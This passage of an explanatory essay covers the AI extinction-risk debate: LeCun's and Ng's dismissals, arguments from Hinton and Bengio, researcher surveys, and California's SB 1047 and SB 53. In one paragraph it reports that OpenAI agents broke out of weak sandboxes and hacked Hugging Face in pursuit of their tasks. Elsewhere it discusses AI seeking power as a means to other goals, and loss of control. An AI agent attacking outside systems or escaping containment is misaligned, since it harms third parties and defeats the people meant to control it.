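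LeCun's other dismissals don't mention cults. He called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, and "complete B.S." in 2024, according to TechSpot. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in 2026, he said that anyone who would block AI as dangerous was a "medieval obscurantist", like the Catholic and Ottoman authorities who resisted the printing press. The phrase "safety priesthood" in the headline of French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* is the journal's own. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that effective altruism was "super toxic", that its followers in AI labs suffered from "paranoia" and that Dario Amodei was "completely deluded".

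Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, prefers to compare the fear to fiction. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). That month Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). But he also defended Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation had set off the latest wave of warnings, against false attacks on his character, and judged some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative.

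### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun also gives scientific reasons for his view. A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. LeCun told TIME that nobody would reach human intelligence by making these models bigger and training them on more data. He called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. In 2024 he said they lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He argued that they are less intelligent than a house cat, and that people overrate them because they assume anyone who uses language well must be clever.

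LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds "world models" for industry, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A world model learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions, so it can compare plans before it acts. In a January interview listed by NYU Courant (2026), the New York University institute where he teaches, LeCun warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end". At VivaTech he conceded that language models were superhuman at translation and some coding, but said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them.

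Geoffrey Hinton thinks language models are much smarter than Yann LeCun believes, as LeCun told TIME. Hinton has said in many interviews that a system can't predict the next word very well unless it understands the words before it. To supply the last line of a long calculation, for instance, it has to do the calculation. Yoshua Bengio's argument depends less on any one technique. He argues that nobody can rule out human-level AI within a few years, so governments should prepare for it while scientists disagree. LeCun's own company strengthens this argument, because its world models, if they succeed, will bring human-level AI closer by a different route.

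LeCun understates how well current AI systems reason, at least in mathematics. In May 2026 he said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", according to Capacity. But in July 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal.

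Many scientists share his doubts about scale. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

LeCun could add that companies now also train their models by trial and error and connect them to software tools, so he may have been right that scale alone wasn't enough. But if these methods have overcome the limits he identified, those limits are no longer a reason to feel safe, whether or not the result still counts as a language model. He did make a forecast that anybody can check when he said at VivaTech that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2027, using Amodei's phrase for the AI that Amodei expects.

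### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun told TIME that intelligence does not correlate with wanting to take over. Most of the cleverest people don't want to lead, he said, and the desire to dominate is found in social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are intelligent but not social, so they don't need it. Humans got this desire from evolution, and a machine with a different history need not have it.

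This is a good answer to the view that intelligence automatically brings ambition. LeCun attributes that view to Hinton, but Hinton argues that a system could seek power without enjoying it, because power helps with almost any goal. He expects people to let AI systems set intermediate goals because long tasks require them. Bengio agrees, and adds that someone might deliberately give a system a harmful goal.

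Orangutans illustrate the difference. All three species are critically endangered, largely because people have cleared their forests for timber and farmland. The orangutans couldn't stop them. Those people wanted the land and had no particular wish to dominate orangutans.

LeCun is still right that a drive for control is not inevitable. Whether AI systems will seek control as a means to other ends depends on the training and tasks developers give them.

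### Can engineers build in the guardrails?

LeCun's third argument is that safety is an engineering problem. He asked TIME to imagine somebody in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on it without a test, hoping that it wouldn't blow up. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast assumes that AI developers will behave that stupidly. LeCun says engineers will "hard-wire" objectives into an AI system so that it can't produce output that breaks its guardrails, whatever its task. He compares writing the guardrails to writing laws for people, which societies already know how to do.

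TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe. Societies could learn from those crashes, but not from an AI failure that killed everyone. Governments also stop airlines from flying aircraft that haven't passed safety tests, and many of LeCun's opponents want a roughly similar rule for powerful AI.

Bengio objects to the comparison with laws because companies with good lawyers find loopholes, and a system much cleverer than the people who wrote its rules would find more. Even OpenAI's boat-racing program, which wasn't clever, found one. Bengio still hopes for safe design, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The same year, Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's concern for her baby. All three prizewinners therefore hope that design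 can make AI safe, and they disagree mainly about how hard that will be. LeCun conceded to TIME that it was a problem "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system.

LeCun's guardrails are also designed for a kind of AI that the leading companies don't sell. Those companies train language models to behave well and add monitoring, which is much weaker than a design that makes bad behaviour impossible. LeCun's design won't protect anyone if language models become powerful enough to be dangerous, so his optimism about safety depends on his view that they won't.

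In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. Better sandboxes may well have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI presumably hadn't asked its agents to attack another company, and an agent that does so in pursuit of its task is a mild case of what Hinton and Bengio fear. LeCun added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, there is little reason to trust the same labs to build his guardrails.

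### One in ten million

Constantin reports that Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century. Two months earlier, Ng had called talk of the threat vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects other scientists' estimates at second hand: below 0.01% for LeCun, 10% to 20% for Hinton (the lower figure is a million times Ng's) and 20% for Bengio.

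Nobody can calculate these numbers from past cases. People often accuse doomers of false precision, but Ng's one in 10 million is also a very confident claim, because he has to be almost certain that the experts who disagree with him are wrong. Someone who gave Hinton's lower figure even a 1% chance of being right would arrive at one in a thousand.

Ng also says that the industry is again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. In 2023 he accused large companies of wanting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Constantin looked into the wave of resignation posts that followed Coxon's and found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating. Within days, tech workers had turned the format into a joke.

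### What AI researchers think

Surveys of ordinary researchers are better evidence of whether the fear belongs to a fringe than the views of eminent scientists, who can be unusual. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. One version of its question asked what probability they put on future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Two other versions went to the remaining respondents, and one of them produced a median of 10%.

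The newest results in the series were collected in 2024 and published in 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. More than half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). The median estimate must therefore have been at least 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% had put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording, according to Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues.

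A larger survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and were invited to take part in the summer of 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

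| Survey | Researchers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 and 2022 | 352 and 738 | Chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 5% both times |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15% of those invited) | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% in one version |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | The same | More than half gave at least 10% |
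| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 (about 4% of those invited) | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |

The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher can put a 10% chance on catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist, just as someone whose biggest worry is the rent may still buy fire insurance. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, although the extinction that pessimists describe would come mainly from losing control of AI.

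Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the organisation behind the question focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that O'Donovan's response rate was far lower and that the team dropped a fifth of its completed surveys. O'Donovan's team reports a 7.6% response rate, but this counts everyone who started the survey.

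Only 15% of the invited researchers answered the 2023 survey, and those worried about AI might have been more likely to respond. To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents. It also checked the answers of those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the result, but it also weakens the result as expert testimony, because people who have hardly thought about a question are guessing. Self-selection can have a much larger effect without such precautions. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%.

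The surveys contradict the claim that only a sect takes the possibility of extinction seriously. Among AI researchers, a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe is an ordinary estimate, so believing it isn't deviant in the sociologists' sense. Yudkowsky's near-certainty and Ng's one in 10 million are both unusual. The surveys don't show that extinction is likely or that most AI researchers expect it.

### Who gains from being believed

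In May 2026 LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, Angelo reported. That is a reasonable warning about Amodei. His company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion when his colleague Evan Hubinger spoke of extinction in September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The warning is equally reasonable about LeCun. In 2023 he worked for a company that gave its AI models away and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so, and he admitted to TIME that the job coloured his opinion "to some extent". He now runs a company worth $3 billion, by Alexander's account, which will attract money more easily if investors believe that language models are a dead end.

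Ng also has investments to protect. *Andrew Ng warns AI hype is distorting its true value*, a post by the venture capital firm boldstart, reports his complaint that talk of wiping out humanity makes companies "look more powerful". The post discloses that Ng and the firm have both invested in CrewAI, which hosted his speech. LeCun and Ng both opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a position that again matched both their interests and their convictions.

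Hinton and Bengio also have something at stake commercially, though less. Hinton spent ten years at Google and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Bengio's nonprofit takes money from donors who worry about AI risk, and it would struggle to raise more if he changed his mind about that risk. Alexander, who sympathises with AI safety, describes both as independent of the big AI companies, which is truer of Bengio than of Hinton, who had only just left Google.

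One way to test whether a commercial interest explains an opinion is to check which came first. Alexander shows from a transcript that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, years before Anthropic existed. LeCun was calling language models an off-ramp well before he had a rival product to sell. It therefore seems likelier that the two men's beliefs shaped their companies than the reverse. LeCun's own remarks about Amodei also undermine the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch. He told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and he called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

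Most people who answer surveys on AI risk have no AI company to promote. If money explained the fear, researchers in industry should report a much higher risk than those in universities, or a much lower one if they were protecting their products. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate was at least 5% in both groups.

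## The label in the fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 the dispute over doomers moved from essays and podcasts into California's legislature. On 7 February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced an AI safety bill, SB 1047. He had assumed that accelerationists would hate it, but he told Semafor that month that they didn't, and that more people seemed angry about his plan to cap the speed of new cars. By July he was comparing the fight to that between the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs in *West Side Story*. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is", he told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

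Readers can check most of both sides' claims against the bill's text. But legislators amended the bill several times, so some objections that were accurate in June no longer were by September.

### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model, which means adjusting it with additional data, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise with inflation.

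Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly stop its training and shut down every copy under the developer's control. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, including any that somebody might add later, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the plan and publish it with trade secrets blacked out.

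Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" remained. It defined four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
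- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The third kind is closest to the loss of control that pessimists fear, but the definition doesn't mention human extinction. It also excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

The bill would have required developers to get an outside audit every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. It would have protected employees who reported dangers and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

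The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The court could also award damages or order the developer to act.

A startup that spent $1 million adapting a covered model for hospitals, using 10^24 operations, would have fallen far below both limits for fine-tuning and needed no safety plan, audit or annual statement. A frontier company that spent $150 million training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have passed both tests and had all the duties. Its penalty could have reached $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. A startup that trained the same model would have had the same duties, because the bill had no exemption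 for young or small companies. Supporters who said the bill didn't apply to startups were right about nearly all of them, but only because few could afford such a training run.

### How the bill changed

In an open letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener said he had added the $100 million minimum after hearing startups' concerns (Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). He also said he had amended the shutdown requirement to make clear that it stopped applying once a model left its developer's possession.

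Legislators made the largest changes to the bill in August. They removed the threat of perjury charges from the developer's statement, replaced a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Some of these changes followed requests from Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had opposed the bill, acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved it but said substantial problems remained.

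### The campaign against it

Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against the bill. The firm used a podcast, open letters and a website, and hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to *Lies and deception*, a hostile article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely. In June, Y Combinator organised a letter signed by about 140 startups, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The venture capitalists' trade association sent its own letter in August (NVCA, 2024). The e/acc founder Guillaume Verdon was on the board of Alliance for the Future, a policy group that also campaigned against the bill.

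Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. Scientists who opposed it included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley. Li wrote an article against the bill without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, as Lovely pointed out in *The Nation* (*California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024).

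The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and, from 26 August, Elon Musk, who called the decision "a tough call" but cited the risk to the public, Fortune (2024) reported. In a reply to Li, Bengio (2024) described the bill as a bare minimum. In September, employees of AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it, according to VentureBeat.

The bill's opponents also made apocalyptic forecasts. LeCun asked in June whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", and said that without open-source AI, startups "will just die". He added that this seemed "pretty apocalyptic" to him.

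### Who said "doomer", "EA" and "cult"

In an August letter to Lofgren, Wiener complained that certain opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" preoccupied with science fiction (Wiener 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). The surviving examples come mostly from writers and campaigners, and only occasionally from the investors, executives and eminent scientists who led the opposition.

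The clearest example from a leading figure in the fight came from Garry Tan of Y Combinator. When somebody posted a list of the bill's supporters that had links to effective altruism, he replied, "EA just doing EA things". This was dismissive, but it didn't accuse anyone of belonging to a cult. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* quoted an opponent, unnamed in its headline, who went further and blamed the bill on an "illusion" promoted by "a handful of delusional think tanks".

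Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future was much harsher, writing in August in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill served the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires". In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which ran the same month in Pirate Wires, a technology publication, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote about a "doomer echo chamber". Reason, a libertarian magazine, described the bill and its backers as "closely tied to E.A. and longtermist funding and organizations", without using the word "doomer".

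The word "cult" is hard to find in the fight over SB 1047. Creati.ai's *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024) attributes it to LeCun, who had used similar language before. But the article identifies his target as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI doomers who did not help draft the bill. That error makes the article poor evidence of what LeCun wrote.

| Date in 2024 | Speaker | Words | Position |
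|---|---|---|---|
| July | Garry Tan | "EA just doing EA things" | Principal |
| July | Yann LeCun | "Cult", but only in an unreliable report | Principal |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz, in its letter to Wiener | None of the three | Principal |
| August | Brian Chau | "unscientific Doomer billionaires" | Allied campaigner |
| August | Dean Ball | "doomer echo chamber" | Allied writer |

Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener a 14-page letter about thresholds, liability and the Constitution, and called Wiener's intentions "laudable" (Andreessen Horowitz (2024)). One of the firm's founders had published the best-known version of the cult charge a year earlier, but the letter did not repeat it. Ramaswamy wanted the senator to change the bill, so he had good reason not to call the senator's allies a cult.

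### The sponsor's money

Tan's remark had a basis in fact. The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California, which campaigns on economic policy. Ball says that the center had received nearly $10 million from the EA grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and that Hendrycks and the center drafted the bill "in all but name".

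Ball also reports that Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services to companies under the bill. This was a real conflict of interest, and it made him resemble one of Bruce Yandle's bootleggers. After Pirate Wires reported on it, he announced that he would give up his stake.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, whose heaviest duties would have fallen on them. Their opposition counts against the other half of the bootlegger theory, that the largest AI companies wanted the bill as a barrier against competitors.

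Ball's more interesting argument is that Wiener, in Sacramento, listened mostly to a small community whose members agreed with one another. He says that doomers got to policymakers first because hardly anyone else had turned up, and that Congress became calmer after hearing from a wider range of experts. Relying on such a small group could have produced a bad bill even if everyone involved was sincere. But Wiener says that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he consulted in 2023, and the August amendments answered several of the opponents' complaints. Ball also takes his description of the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking" from a post on LessWrong, one of that community's main forums, which weakens his claim that its members agreed with one another.

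### Did developers risk prison?

Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill at the time required developers to certify facts about their models and testing under penalty of perjury. Perjury means deliberately lying under oath, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not have qualified. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* traces the jail claim to this clause.

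Other opponents described the clause more accurately. On its website, a16z warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities "could land a developer in jail for perjury", and NVCA listed the same penalty. Both statements were true of the earlier text, although readers might not have realised that the penalty applied only to deliberate lies.

Ramaswamy made the best argument against the clause. An officer would have had to swear to a judgement about how much harm a new model might do, which nobody can know precisely. Cautious lawyers would have told companies to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less useful to the state. But he went too far in suggesting that an officer might face criminal charges for leaving out some dire but unlikely consequence, because, as he wrote in his own letter, perjury requires knowledge of the facts.

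The final bill still required a senior officer to sign a statement, but no longer under penalty of perjury. Chau conceded that the bill had improved on criminal liability, but said the earlier version would have meant "arresting researchers for publishing open source models". The bill never made publishing a model a crime. Chau also wrote that the new version would fine people enough to bankrupt "any individual or small company", although hardly any of them could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered.

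### Open-source models

Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch will devastate the open-source community". A developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so if the bill had required that, it would have banned open release of the largest models.

Wiener said he had never intended this. By early August the shutdown duty covered modified or copied versions only if the developer controlled them, but Ramaswamy pointed out that the text didn't set the same limit for the original model. The final text did, so the objection, which had helped expose loose drafting, no longer applied to the bill that reached Newsom.

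A second objection, that the bill would be harder on open models, still applied after all the amendments. The bill required developers to take reasonable care before release that neither their model nor copies altered by other people would cause a critical harm. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block customers. A company that publishes its model can't, and other people may remove the safeguards. Meta would therefore have had to take more care before releasing a very powerful open model than OpenAI would before selling access to a similar one.

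Supporters could reasonably reply that this difference was the purpose of the rule, because nobody can withdraw an openly released model after finding that it helps people make biological weapons. But opponents were right that the bill would have discouraged some open releases. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who sympathised with the aim of making developers accountable, told Goldman that the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers. Ball's prediction of the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI" was much less certain, because the bill restricted a release only if it posed an unreasonable risk.

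### Startups, liability and vague standards

Ramaswamy argued that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, because developers were using about four times as much computing every year. He compared them to export controls from the 1990s whose limits a modern smartphone would exceed. This would have been a strong argument against a threshold based only on computing, but the bill also set a minimum cost. If the price of computing fell by half, a startup could train a model with 10^26 operations for half as much, and the bill might no longer cover the model.

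He also claimed that startups' training costs "routinely" exceeded $100 million. His evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but they hadn't necessarily spent it on computing for one model. But he was right that the early August text set no minimum cost for companies that fine-tuned a covered model. The final version added the $10 million minimum.

Y Combinator made a weaker version of the complaint, saying that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software" or to Google's search algorithm. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but ordinary software would not have met its thresholds for computing power and cost.

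Wiener's July letter understated developers' liability under the bill. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Yet Anthropic was asking him that summer to drop the bill's "broad pre-harm enforcement", and even the final version let the Attorney General act against an imminent threat to public safety. His claim that people could already sue developers for harm under existing law was stronger. Ramaswamy answered that contracts between developers and users limit many such claims. But a contract with a user wouldn't normally bind a third party, such as someone whose hospital lost power in a cyberattack.

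The charge of vagueness was partly sound. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" to doctors and manufacturers, but in those fields they can compare a defendant's conduct with established practice. AI developers had few agreed standards for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The bill told courts to consider how a developer's plan compared with those of similar companies, which would have helped only after several companies had written good ones. The bill also had at least one apparent drafting error: read literally, its definition of an altered copy included modest fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million, though the drafters presumably meant to include cheaper work too.

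Some opponents responded to this uncertainty by describing the bill as a demand for perfection. Andreessen Horowitz said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes. The text at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* likewise said that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. It was describing an early draft's conditions for an exemption that developers did not have to seek.

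### Who should regulate AI?

Lofgren and her colleagues thought Congress should deal with threats such as biological weapons, and OpenAI agreed. A single national law would be simpler for companies, and the federal government knows far more about weapons than California does. Wiener said he too would prefer a national law, but he didn't expect Congress to pass one. Hendrycks argued that a state law would be harder to undo than President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump canceled four months after the veto.

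The constitutional question remains open because no court considered the bill. Wiener said it applied to any developer doing business in California, so companies couldn't escape it by moving to Texas. Ramaswamy replied that the text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. The final definition of "developer" doesn't mention California, so Ramaswamy had found another weakness in the drafting.

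Lofgren also objected that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting existing harms such as deepfakes. Wiener replied that the bill dealt with attacks on power grids and banks and with new pathogens, and that the legislature was considering separate bills on deepfakes and discrimination. The bill's definition of critical harm supports his description of it. Some supporters did fear extinction, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, but as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote, supporters needn't be "Yudkowskyan" doomers (Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*).

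### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew during the summer's campaign, but most legislators did not come to see the bill as the work of a sect, and it kept large majorities. The Assembly approved it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article.

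Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Earlier that month he had said it could have "a chilling effect on the industry" (ABC News, *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*). *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), his official explanation, gives different reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it ignored where people would use a model, so a large system would face strict rules even for basic tasks.

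Newsom's veto message doesn't contain the words "cult", "doomer" or "effective altruism". In it, he called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view of "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and said that a California-only approach might well be justified.

If the label influenced Newsom, the likeliest sign is his repeated demand for evidence. He wanted policy based on "empirical evidence and science", and he contrasted the bill with laws against "specific, known risks". Chau had called the sponsors' concerns non-empirical, and Lofgren had called the risks hypothetical. But Newsom could have taken this point from Lofgren, or from any of the scientists who opposed the bill, without thinking of its supporters as believers. A governor would also be unlikely to insult them in an official message,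 whatever he thought in private. Newsom didn't adopt the label in public, but we can't tell from the message whether it influenced him.

Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). A group of AI developers who shared a house held an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, 2025).

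Ball was more conciliatory, though only weeks before the veto he had written about "toxic" influences and a doomer echo chamber. The day after the veto, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he described the AI safety movement as a "long-term friend" of people who want technology to transform the world for the better, but he still thought its ideas about intelligence were often naïve. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts, such as whistleblower protections and transparency rules, and thought something sensible would emerge.

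### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to study frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which, according to his office, turned safety commitments that companies had already made voluntarily into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its requirements only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

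That threshold casts doubt on the first reason Newsom gave in 2024. He vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, then signed SB 53, which has the same limit. More plausibly, he changed his mind because SB 53 put a lighter burden on companies and the experts' report made it politically safer to sign. Both bills had the same author and arose from the same worry about catastrophe. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because he thought its supporters were a doomsday cult, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53.

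## "Doomer" as a word of US government in 2025

While Senator Wiener was writing SB 53 in Sacramento, White House officials began to use the word "doomer". Two of the officials who attacked AI safety groups that year came from venture capital. David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto "czar", had his own investment firm, Craft Ventures. According to Lichtenberg's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025), the firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when Sacks began advising the government. Sriram Krishnan, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

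Sacks stayed close to the industry he had come from. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) described the plan's launch in July as a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy". In November, *David Sacks* (a16z, 2025) advertised a podcast on which Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz exposed the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies.

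Sacks wrote about doomers in his posts on X, but in the government's 2025 orders and plans, he and his colleagues defended the same policies with other arguments, mostly about red tape, political bias and China.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest early statement of the new policy at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He told the other governments that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). More than 60 countries then signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

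One of Vance's two arguments against safety rules was that they could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. This claim is about priorities and leaves open how large the danger is. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving commentary, quotes Vance's concession that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

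Vance also made Bruce Yandle's argument that businesses seek regulation for their own gain, but left out Yandle's "Baptists", who support it for moral reasons. He said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively very often already have an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for a safety rule, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would help the public or the incumbent.

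The largest companies were mostly asking for less regulation, though that is a good question to ask about any bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 the year before. Five months after the speech, a ban on state AI laws was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

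Vance made both arguments without calling anyone a doomer, but his sympathisers used stronger language. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls President Biden's approach to AI "fundamentally fear-based".

### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

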